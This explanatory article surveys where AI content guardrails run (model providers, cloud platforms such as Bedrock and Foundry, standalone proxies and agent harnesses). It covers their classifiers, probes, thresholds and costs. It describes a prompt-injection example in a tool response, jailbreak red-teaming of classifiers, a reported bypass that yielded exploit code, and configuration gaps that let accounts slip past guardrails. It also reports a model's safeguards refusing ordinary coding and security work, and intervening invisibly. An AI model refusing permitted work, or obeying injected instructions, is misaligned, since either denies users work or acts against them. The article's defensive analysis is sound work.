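# Where content filtering for AI systems runs: model providers, cloud platforms and separate proxies

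## What a content guardrail is and where it can run

A content guardrail is a check that reads the text going into or out of a language model and allows it, blocks it, redacts part of it or flags it for later review. Companies that build products on language models use guardrails to refuse requests for help with a crime, keep customers' personal data out of prompts and keep abusive text out of answers. *Guardrails*, the manual for agentgateway's guardrail product, describes checks that run before a request reaches the model, before a response reaches the user, or both. A company can build the check into its own application, use one provided by the model's developer or by the cloud platform that serves the model, or send its traffic through a separate filtering service. This choice determines which text the check can read and what it can stop.

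Many guardrails rely on a classifier, a model that scores text for a category of risk, such as violence or a leak of personal data. A threshold turns the score into a decision. LiteLLM's *Guardrails*, the manual of a service that relays requests to models from many providers, gives a sample configuration in which the service masks a credit card number if the personal data detector is at least 0.8 confident, and an email address if it is at least 0.6 confident. Suppose the detector scores a sixteen-digit number at 0.7 as a possible card number. With the threshold at 0.8, the service lets it through. If it really was a card number, the guardrail has missed text it should have caught, which is a false negative. A threshold of 0.6 would make the service mask the number, but masking a harmless order reference would be a false positive. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases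 the other, and only a better classifier reduces both.

False positives can also come from text that the user didn't write. Claude Desktop and Cowork, two applications from the AI company Anthropic, send a long system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) with every request. LiteLLM warns that a strict filter for attacks can block that prompt even when the user's words are harmless. It offers a setting that excludes the system prompt from the scan, which prevents these false positives but leaves the system prompt unchecked.

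### One request, from the customer to a tool and back

An agent is a model running in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and continues. The harness is the program that runs the loop. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes it as the part that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. A tool call is the model's request to run a function with given arguments, and the tool response is the data the function returns. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own." It emits a structured request, and either the customer's code or Anthropic's servers carry it out.

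An online shop's customer-service agent might have tools to look up an account, issue a refund and send an email. If a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back, a check could run at every step of handling the request.

1. The shop's application receives the message. It has a record of who is logged in, and it can screen the text before anything leaves the company.
2. The harness adds the agent's instructions and a description of the three tools, and sends the whole bundle off to the model. If the shop uses a standalone proxy, a separate service that inspects an application's model traffic on its way, the bundle passes through the proxy here.
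3. The request arrives at the cloud endpoint, the address at which a cloud platform serves the model. Administrators write rules for every account or project in the platform's control plane, and the platform can apply those rules here.
4. The model provider, which is the company that develops the model and runs it or licenses it to the cloud platform, may have classifiers of its own around the model. Then the model processes the text, and its training may lead it to refuse.
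5. The model answers with a tool call: look up this customer's account. The answer travels back past the same points, and a check at each of them can inspect it.
6. The harness receives the call and can reject it or run it. Some companies send tool traffic through a gateway, a managed entry point for calls to models, tools or other agents, and a check can sit there too.
7. The account record comes back as the tool response. The harness can screen it before the model receives it. The record may hold text from an outsider, for instance a delivery note that orders the agent to refund every purchase. If the model wrongly treats such text as an instruction, that is a prompt injection.

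The loop then starts again. Under Anthropic's protocol, the harness resends the earlier messages in each round, along with the model's last answer and the new tool response. If the model uses one tool at a time, the broken kettle complaint takes four requests. The model responds to the first three with calls to the lookup, refund and email tools, in that order, and to the fourth with a reply to the customer. A check on model traffic therefore runs four times, and from the second request on, the text it checks includes the account record.

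An enforcement point is the place in this path where a decision to allow or block takes effect. The decision may come from somewhere else. For example, LiteLLM has an interface that lets its proxy send the text of a request to an outside service and enforce the verdict the service returns. The control plane, where an administrator writes rules, is also separate from the enforcement point, where the platform applies them during a request.

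### How a standalone proxy works

Cloudflare's *Introducing Guardrails in AI Gateway* (2025) announced a typical content guardrail on 26 February. Cloudflare runs a large network for web traffic, and its AI Gateway is a proxy between the customer's application and model providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Cloudflare's *Guardrails* divides the work into intercepting the traffic, inspecting it and applying an action.

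Liao's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes how Cloudflare's AI Gateway handles one prompt. A user asks OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini model how to steal company data without detection. The gateway intercepts the prompt and sends it to Llama Guard 3 8B, a content classifier from Meta that runs on Cloudflare's own hardware. Llama Guard marks the prompt as unsafe in the category "Non-Violent Crimes". The customer has set that category to "block", so the gateway returns an error without contacting OpenAI, and the customer pays OpenAI nothing. If the category had been set to "flag", the gateway would have forwarded the prompt and recorded the finding. When a prompt passes, the gateway forwards it and checks the model's answer in the same way before the user receives it.

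Cloudflare's *Set up Guardrails* lists three actions (flag, ignore and block) that an administrator can choose for each category, separately for prompts and responses. Blocked prompts and blocked responses produce different error codes, so the application can show a fitting message. The gateway logs every request, including those that pass, and an identifier links each log entry to the classifier's finding.

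According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, Llama Guard scores text in thirteen categories, from violent crimes to elections, and a smaller model, Prompt Guard 2, checks for prompt injection. Cloudflare does not use Llama Guard's fourteenth category, abuse of code interpreters. The gateway splits long texts into chunks and sends each chunk to the classifier separately.

Cloudflare estimates that these checks typically add about 500 milliseconds per request, and more for large requests. That delay is tolerable for a single question to a chatbot, but the shop's agent makes four requests for one kettle, which adds about two seconds. The later requests are also larger because they carry the whole conversation.

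The proxy also needs a rule for when the classifier does not respond. If the customer has set any category to "block", the proxy blocks the request. If categories are only set to "flag", the request goes through unchecked, so a customer who chose "flag" to avoid blocking false positives has no checks during an outage.

Streaming, in which the user sees the answer word by word as the model writes it, causes a harder problem, because a check on the complete answer comes too late for the words already on the screen. Cloudflare's solution depends on which of its two addresses handles the request. At the gateway's own address, the proxy holds the answer until it is complete, checks it, and then either blocks it or delivers it in one piece, so the user loses the streaming. At the address of Cloudflare's general programming interface, the proxy checks the answer and logs the result, but the user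 receives the full text even if the answer fails the check and the guardrail is set to "block". Cloudflare says full support for streaming is on its roadmap.

One reason to buy such a service is to apply the same policy to models from several providers. Liao argues that providers differ in philosophy, tolerance for risk and legal obligations, so their models have different safety behaviour, and a developer who switches models cannot count on the new one to treat the same prompt the same way. Liao writes as a vendor and does not measure how large these differences are. But a single policy can be useful even if they are small. If the shop uses a cheap model for simple questions and an expensive one for disputes, it would otherwise have to configure two filters with different categories and keep them consistent.

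A proxy also gives the shop a single log of what users asked, what each model answered and which rule applied. The shop can show this log to an auditor. According to Cloudflare's *Changelog*, customers of its proxy have been able to call models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cloudflare itself through one interface since May 2026, and since August 2026 the log has been able to include a verified user identity that does not depend on what the application reports.

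A proxy checks only the traffic that applications send to it. If one team at the shop calls a provider directly with its own key, the proxy neither applies its policy nor logs the call. A mistake in the proxy's central settings can also affect every application that uses it. In Cloudflare's API, for example, an administrator who updates another setting and omits the guardrails section turns the guardrails off.

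### Five places for a check

Cloudflare's proxy is one of five places on the path where a check can run. The five places differ in what a check can inspect, what it can stop, and whose policy it applies.

| Place | What it sees | What it can stop | Whose policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's trained behaviour | Everything in the request that reaches the model | The model's own answer or tool call, through a refusal | The provider's, which the customer can adjust to some extent through instructions |
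| The provider's classifiers | Text going into and out of the provider's models | A prompt or an answer | The provider's |
| The cloud control plane | Traffic to models on that platform, in the accounts that the rule covers | A prompt or an answer at the platform's endpoint | The customer's administrators, within the options that the platform offers |
| A standalone proxy | Whatever applications send through it, for any provider | A prompt before it reaches the provider, an answer before it reaches the application | The customer's, often one policy for many applications |
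| The application or harness | The user's identity, the conversation, tool calls, tool responses and the company's own data | A prompt, an answer, or a tool call before the harness runs it | That of the team that built the application |

The harness has access to the most information about a single application. For example, it can check whether the account in a refund call belongs to the logged-in customer. A proxy can read the account number in the same call but has nothing to compare it with unless the application supplies more information. However, one proxy policy can cover forty applications whose teams would otherwise each write their own checks.

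Even when all traffic goes through a proxy, the proxy may not check every part of each message. LiteLLM documents this limitation for its connection to Lakera, an outside security service. In a test of one version, a request with suspicious text only in the instructions field reached the model provider. LiteLLM also has not verified that this connection covers tool calls over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

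Whether a check can stop a tool call also depends on who runs the tool. The shop runs its three tools itself, so the harness can check each call before executing it. Anthropic runs certain other tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished before the application receives the response. A proxy or harness can then withhold the result but can't prevent the operation.

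Companies can combine these filtering locations. For example, LiteLLM's proxy can call the content filters of the large cloud platforms, including Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and Google's Model Armor. The cloud company's classifier checks the text, and the customer's proxy acts on the result.

### Content, permission and monitoring

Vendors use the word "guardrail" for much more than reading text. LiteLLM's list of guardrails includes moderation services, tools that mask personal data, rules about which functions a model may call, and a product that shortens long documents to use fewer tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. In OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, guardrails are part of the written instructions that define how an agent behaves. These are different jobs, and a check that does one well may be useless for the others.

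Judging content means deciding whether a piece of text is acceptable. Cloudflare's thirteen categories are used for this, as are checks on tool responses. LiteLLM's *MCP Guardrails*, for example, describes a check that runs after a tool returns data and before the data reaches the model, which is the right moment to catch the hostile delivery note in the shop's account record.

Granting permission means deciding whether an agent may take a particular action. Suppose the shop's agent proposes a refund of 900 for a kettle that cost 40. The tool call consists of a function name, an account number and an amount, with no hate, violence or request for help with a crime for a content classifier to flag. Whether to allow the refund depends on facts outside the text: what the customer paid, whether the customer is who they claim to be, and how much the agent may refund without approval. A sample test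 in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes similar conditions, requiring a support agent to verify the customer's identity, keep the refund to 100 or less and send a confirmation. That test grades the agent after a trial run, whereas a permission check must happen before the refund is issued.

Products already offer such checks under different names. LiteLLM's *Tool Permission Guardrail* lets a customer write rules that allow or deny tools by name, so the shop could allow lookups and emails but deny refunds. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* uses "guardrails" for automatic checks on input, output and tool behaviour, and "human review" for a pause in which a person or a policy approves a sensitive action.

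Monitoring means watching one or more runs for signs that something has gone wrong. It uses the trajectory, the ordered record of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool responses in one run. A monitor doesn't have to block anything. LiteLLM has a mode that scans requests and answers after the call has finished and records what it would have blocked, which adds no delay and lets a company test a new rule before enforcing it. In August 2026 Cloudflare added a monitor based on spending. According to its changelog, the gateway calculates the 95th percentile of each user's session costs over the last 30 days and flags a session that exceeds both this figure and a limit for the whole organisation. The jump may point to a stolen password or a misbehaving agent. Because the monitor measures spending on models, it would miss an agent that refunded the wrong customer while using the usual number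 of tokens.

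## Filtering by the model provider

Model providers may use "built-in safety" to mean either of two mechanisms. A provider can train a model to decline dangerous requests, in which case the model writes the refusal itself. The provider can also run classifiers that check the prompt and the answer and can stop the exchange regardless of what the model would have written.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company describes the model's safeguards as trained refusals, classifiers that act during a conversation and later analysis of usage for patterns of misuse, and concedes that none of them is a perfect defence alone. Anthropic also offers the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. The *System Card* (2026) for the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos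 5.1, also describes one model in two configurations.

A security employee at the online shop might paste in a published report on a break-in at another retailer and ask for a summary and a list of signs to look for in the shop's own logs. The model might answer, because this is ordinary defensive work. But a classifier for cyberattacks may score the text above its threshold, and then the provider blocks an answer that the model would have given. The classifier can also pass the request, and the model then summarises the report but declines to repeat the attack code printed in it. The shop can sometimes change the model's behaviour by explaining the task in the system prompt, but only the provider can move the classifier's threshold.

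Providers add classifiers because models trained to refuse harmful requests still fail too often against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested one of Anthropic's models on jailbreak attempts that they had kept out of the classifiers' training. The model alone refused 14% of them, while the system with classifiers refused over 95%.

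### Scoring the prompt, then the answer

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the list allowed explanations of high-school chemistry and blocked advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote example questions and answers for each category, and the team added translations, paraphrases and known types of attack. They trained the classifiers, which are themselves language models, on these examples. To cover a new danger, the team can edit the list and generate new examples.

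One classifier scored the prompt. A second one scored the answer while the model was writing it. After each token, it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer once the estimate passed the threshold. The training objective was

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\ p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

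where $y$ is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and $t_{1:T'}$ stands for its first $T'$ tokens. The sum penalises the classifier at every point in the answer where its estimate differs from the final label. The other term, with weight $\lambda$, preserves its general ability to predict text. Unlike Cloudflare's proxy, this system can stream an answer and also block it partway. The user may still see the harmless beginning of an answer that the classifier later stops.

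Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on most dangerous questions in a field. The participants had to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Over an estimated 3,000+ hours, none of them got past the classifiers to obtain answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model provides. One report seemed to succeed because a software error let the system deliver up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged the answer.

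That prototype refused far more requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues then trained improved classifiers from a smaller model, this time for chemical weapons. This system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts. On live traffic it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in 260 requests, and it added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. The team tested it with automated evaluations, so the 3,000 hours of human attacks on the stricter prototype are only indirect evidence about this more practical system.

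### Scoring the exchange, and spending less on it

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* attacks that had defeated this pair of classifiers. An answer can look harmless to a classifier that has not seen the question, so they replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which scores the prompt first and then the answer as it is generated, together with the prompt. The new classifier needed about 50% more computation than the old pair because a larger model now read every answer.

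Putting a smaller classifier in front of the larger one reduces the cost. The smaller classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier, which makes the decision. A false positive at the first stage only triggers a second check, so the first stage's threshold can be low. The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the large one, and about 10% of traffic goes on to the second stage, so the cascade costs about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the large classifier on every exchange. The small classifier accounts for roughly 77% of the cascade's cost. Newer classifier models and better engineering reduced the cost further.

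Most of the remaining cost came from running a separate model on all traffic, and a probe removes that need. As a language model processes each token, it computes activations, which are long lists of numbers at every layer of its network. A probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers. The linear probe that Cunningham and colleagues used computes

$$p_t = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t + b)$$

where $\psi_t$ contains the activations at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The model has to compute $\psi_t$ anyway to write its answer, so the weighted sum is the only extra work. For a version of Google's open model Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, they estimate this at about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate classifier of 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, some 20,000 times as many.

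A probe that scored each token separately would block many harmless answers because of one odd word. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training, and in use it keeps a running average. They also found that the probe and the separate classifiers tend to make different mistakes, so combining the probe with a classifier works better than combining two classifiers. In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier. The decision is then based on a weighted sum of both scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

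Only a party with access to the model's activations can run a probe. A standalone proxy in front of a closed model receives only text, so its operator has to pay to run a separate model on that text. A provider can add a probe at almost no cost, which makes it easier to include filtering in the price of the model.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the four designs, classing an attack as "high-risk" if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about CBRN weapons.

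| Design | Computation (older pair = 100) | High-risk attacks found per million red-team queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the compute the older classifiers used, not of the compute needed to run the model. If the older pair added roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the final system would add less than 1%, but this is only a rough guide because the two papers used different models.

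The evidence for better protection is weaker because the attack rates are based on few attacks. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk attacks on the older pair in 695,000 queries, and one on the final system in 198,000. At the older rate, 198,000 queries would have produced three or four, so finding only one could partly be luck. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody found one for the cascade without a probe during its bounty programme either, but expert red-teamers outside the programme later found some universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

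The 0.05% refusal rate, about one request in 2,000, comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the team scored in a "shadow" trial without letting the classifiers interfere. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper. Their own comparison shows a smaller improvement, from 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a chemist would be refused more often than the average user.

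### Probes for cyber misuse in Gemini

Requests for help with cyberattacks are harder for such filters to detect, because an attacker's questions resemble a defender's and sometimes any programmer's. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to detect these requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers tested their probes on prompts and did not study answers. Their work informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini.

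Long prompts caused the first difficulty. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so one harmful request added to a huge collection of code barely changes the average. The simplest probe missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts. The team instead selected a probe that averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, and it missed only 3%. The team could also have trained an ordinary probe on long prompts, but that would have made training 22 times as expensive.

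The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each prompt. Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade that passes prompts scoring below a lower threshold, flags those scoring above an upper one, and sends the rest to Flash. In one configuration, which sent 8% of prompts to Flash, the cascade made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, though the researchers warn that the error margins overlap. They put the cost of such a cascade at about a fiftieth of Flash's.

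On its own, the probe was about as accurate as Flash, with a weighted error of 2.6% against 2.0%. Their mistakes differed by type of prompt:

| Test set | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless longer conversations about security wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
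| Attacks missed in automated red-teaming | 42.5% | 20.7% |

These results come from deliberately difficult test sets, so the 6.7% is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.05% of live traffic. The paper's main text gives no refusal rate for live Gemini traffic. Both methods did poorly in red-teaming, and Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

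The weighted error also shows how a provider can end up accepting many false positives among security professionals. To choose the probe's threshold, Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to a false positive on an ordinary prompt, 5 to a missed attack, and 2 to a false positive on a harmless security question. The first error therefore counts 25 times as much as the last. That makes sense for a service whose users mostly ask about topics other than security, but a company full of security analysts would choose different weights.

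### What happens after a flag

The simplest response to a flag is to refuse the request. For Fable 5, Anthropic instead usually passes the request to a less capable model, which it calls a fallback. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology. A fallback makes a false positive less disruptive, because the employee with the break-in report still gets her summary, though from a weaker model.

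Developers who call Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface don't get this automatically. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the model's system card, the interface returns a refusal with a category, and the developer's software has to handle it. If the filter blocks the third request from the shop's refund agent, for example, the harness will have issued the refund but not yet sent the email. The harness needs a rule for this case, such as calling another model or handing the conversation to a person. In Anthropic's own tests on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark in which a model operates a computer, both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on tasks where the safeguards intervened.

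A provider can also let an exchange continue while monitoring it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic decides whether to allow, monitor or block cyber-related prompts. Later analysis can prompt a review of the account, which may reveal misuse spread over many harmless-looking requests. Some business customers object to the provider's employees reading their records. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes a planned scheme for human review without Anthropic's staff.

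Users need to know when a filter has acted. A hidden intervention is worse for a customer than a refusal, because a developer who gets a poor answer may spend days looking for the fault in their own code. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard against using it to develop advanced language models, and users could not see when it intervened. After protests, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Anthropic made the safeguard visible and then changed the system card to describe a fallback to an Opus model.

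### Whose rules the filters enforce

Provider filters enforce the provider's usage policy, and the most elaborate of them target harms to the public at large. For Fable 5's cyber classifiers, Anthropic has published the intended boundaries:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk dual use, which includes penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and writing code that exploits a vulnerability. Anthropic blocks this too, until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.
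- Low-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
- Benign use, which includes debugging, analysing logs, installing patches and reading news about attacks. The classifiers should let all of it through.

These classifiers do not cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, although Anthropic blocks some such topics by other means. For example, a customer who falsely claims that a kettle arrived broken is defrauding the shop, but a cyber classifier is not designed to detect this. Anthropic's filters also do not enforce the shop's refund limit, which Anthropic has never seen and could not apply to other customers.

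Netskope's *Why Native AI Guardrails Fail SecOps* (2026) makes the stronger claim that provider guardrails exist to protect the provider from legal liability and the loss of its intellectual property. Netskope sells its own guardrails, so it gains if readers agree. The newsletter Natural 20 gives the claim some support by reporting that Fable 5's safeguards also cover distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers. But the biology and cyber filters address dangers to people who have no contract with anyone involved, and they annoy paying customers, so providers may want to prevent a catastrophe as well as avoid the blame for it.

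Whatever its motive, Netskope is right that one policy can't fit every employee. Security researchers need to work with malicious code, for example, which human resources staff never have to do. Provider filters also don't stop staff from sending confidential documents to the provider. Netskope also complains that customers can't tell when or why a guardrail acted. This is less convincing for Fable 5, because its API returns a refusal category, though a security team would still have to collect the refusals from each application to see which employees caused them.

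### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Complaints about Fable 5 began within a day of its release on 9 June 2026. Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that the model was refusing customers' harmless questions. In *False Positives*, the trade outlet it-daily described a case in which the system would not look for unused lines in source code without first switching to Opus. Developers working in C, C++ and Rust seemed to be affected most. Words in their files such as "hook" or "unsafe", which is an ordinary keyword in Rust, could cause a block. Netskope reported that security professionals could not use the model for anything related to their work, even reading blog posts about security.

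Anthropic says it deliberately set the classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless. It says it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that fewer harmful requests would get through. According to an Anthropic figure reported by Natural 20, fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions on average during the launch period. That average is compatible with the complaints about false positives, since a copywriter might never trigger a fallback while a security analyst triggers one in every session.

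A false negative then caused far more trouble. Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government learned of this and imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that the bypass had only reached into the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

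Anthropic presents the episode as a case for the margin, because a bypass that reaches only the margin exposes nothing very dangerous. The same facts also support the critics, because if many other models can do the work that Fable 5 refuses, an attacker can use one of those, and the refusal mainly inconveniences the defender. The director of Netskope's threat research team writes that when a guardrail blocks his research, he tries to get around it or switches to a model that will do the work. Anthropic partly agrees, saying that it is beneficial to let Fable 5 find and fix vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find.

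The false positives have since become less frequent. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it believed the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the August fix, in which the company rewrote the classifier's constitution with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, fallbacks on biology fell by about 85%. The company says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests but doesn't say how many it misses, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from a better classifier and how much from a more permissive one.

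Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 has roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

Security professionals' complaints fall into two groups under Anthropic's categories. Anthropic counts a blocked blog post or log analysis as a false positive, and a better classifier can reduce such errors. It blocks penetration tests intentionally. A tester and a criminal may type the same words, and a text classifier cannot determine from the prompt whether the system's owner has given permission. Anthropic therefore checks the person instead. It provides Mythos 5 to vetted partners and runs a verification programme that gives life scientists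 access to models with more permissive biology filters.

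## Filtering in the cloud control plane

A model provider's filters enforce the provider's policy, so a company with its own rules has to apply them elsewhere. Many companies use models through a cloud platform, such as Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Foundry or Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The platform can identify the account or project each call belongs to, so an administrator can decide in the control plane which calls the platform's classifiers check.

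The classifiers do much the same job as those in a standalone proxy, but the control plane can cover more applications. Suppose the online shop runs forty applications in forty accounts. A proxy covers only those that send their traffic through it, whereas the platform applies a central rule to every model call those accounts make on it, including calls from applications added later. Developers don't have to change their code and can't forget to add the filter. They may still be able to weaken it, though, and the three platforms differ a lot on this point.

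### Amazon Bedrock: the strictest rule wins

In Bedrock, a guardrail is a stored configuration that combines several filters. *Bedrock Guardrails*, part of Mozilla.ai's documentation, lists the types:

- Content filters score text for categories such as hate and violence, and also look for prompt attacks.
- Denied topics are subjects that the customer rules out, such as medical advice from a kettle shop.
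- Word filters block particular words.
- Sensitive information filters find personal data and can mask it.
- Contextual grounding checks compare an answer with source material to catch invented claims.
- Automated Reasoning checks test an answer against formal rules, for example whether a chatbot has described the shop's returns policy correctly.

A customer can use these filters without calling a model on Bedrock. The ApplyGuardrail function takes a piece of text, runs the guardrail on it and returns the result, so the shop could screen prompts for a model on its own servers. In June 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud division, added a second function, InvokeGuardrailChecks. According to AI Radar's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026), it needs no stored guardrail and returns scores between 0 and 1, and the caller sets the thresholds. With both functions,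 text goes unfiltered unless the developer has the application make the call and act on the result.

Organisation-wide enforcement removes that dependence on the developer. AWS made it generally available on 3 April 2026 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). Setting it up takes five steps.

1. In the management account, which administers all the others, an administrator creates a guardrail and chooses its filters. A guardrail works only in one region (a geographic area where AWS runs data centres), so a company active in three regions needs three.
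2. The administrator saves the guardrail as a numbered version. AWS does not accept a draft here. Nobody can edit a numbered version, so member accounts cannot alter a rule that is already in force.
3. The administrator gives the member accounts permission to use the guardrail.
4. The administrator writes a policy, a short text file that names the guardrail and its version, and attaches it to the whole organisation, a group of accounts or a single account. Accounts below that point inherit it.
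5. Someone sends a test request from a member account. The response includes information about the enforced guardrail.

The policy can also set which models the guardrail covers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies* describes a list of included models and a list of excluded models, and a model on both is excluded. Its sample policy includes all models and then excludes two embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), a tutorial from the preview period, explains that guardrails do not support embedding models and that calls to them under an enforced guardrail produced an error. This is probably why the sample policy excludes them. An administrator who chose "all models" could therefore have broken the shop's product search.

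Another setting controls how much of each prompt the guardrail checks. Developers can tag the parts of a prompt that they want Bedrock to screen. Tagging helps when an application sends the same long, already reviewed system prompt with every request, since checking it again costs money and, as LiteLLM found with Claude Desktop, can cause false positives. The administrator can choose "selective" checking, which follows the tags, or "comprehensive", which screens everything regardless of tags.

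Under selective checking, if a developer uses no tags, Bedrock checks all of the conversation's messages but none of the system prompt. If a developer tags one harmless sentence in a message, Bedrock checks that sentence and skips the rest. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* therefore recommends comprehensive checking wherever the administrator doesn't want to rely on developers to tag correctly. The preview tutorial told administrators to set the tags to "ignore" so that member accounts could not get around the guardrail, but its sample policy set them to "honor", so member accounts could still get around it if an administrator copied the sample.

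Central rules apply alongside the ones that teams write themselves. A call may fall under three guardrails, one from the organisation, one from the account and one that the developer names in the request. Bedrock runs all three, and where they disagree, the most restrictive control applies. A team can add restrictions but can't remove central ones. This protects the central policy, but it also prevents teams from fixing that policy's false positives. If the organisation's violence filter blocks questions about kitchen knives, the team that sells knives has to ask an administrator for a different policy on its account.

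Central enforcement can also cause a widespread outage. AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* warns that an incorrect or malformed guardrail identifier makes every Bedrock call in the target organisation fail. One typing error could take all forty of the shop's applications offline. Blocking every call is safer than letting unchecked prompts through, but the customer who wants a refund for a broken kettle still gets no answer. AWS recommends attaching a new policy to a few accounts first, confirming which policy applies to them, and monitoring the alerts for invalid policies. It also notes that the checks count towards each member account's usage limits, so a busy application could reach a limit because of a rule its own team did not write.

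An enforced guardrail can contain every filter type except Automated Reasoning checks. Including them causes runtime failures, according to the preview tutorial, and AWS kept the exclusion when the feature left preview. If the shop wants to test its chatbot's statements about returns against formal rules, the chatbot's team has to set up that check itself.

### Microsoft Foundry: the agent's rule replaces the model's

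By default, Microsoft assigns a guardrail called Microsoft.DefaultV2 to the models it sells in Foundry, except audio models. Each Foundry guardrail is a set of controls, and each control specifies a risk, the points at which to scan for it, and an action. For a model, the action can be to annotate, which returns the finding to the application and lets the text through, or to annotate and block. For an agent, the only available action is to block.

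For hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, the classifier rates text as safe, low, medium or high in severity, and the cloud customer sets the threshold. A threshold of Low flags everything rated low or above, while a threshold of High flags only text rated high. If a shopper writes that he could strangle whoever designed his kettle, and the classifier rates the message as low-severity violence, the shop's filter blocks it at the Low setting but accepts it at Medium or High.

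Low is therefore the strictest setting, but Microsoft's table labels Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive", which contradicts the definitions beside them. The same mistake appears in the troubleshooting advice, which lists High as a possible cause of too much blocking. An administrator who wants maximum protection and trusts the labels would choose the weakest filter.

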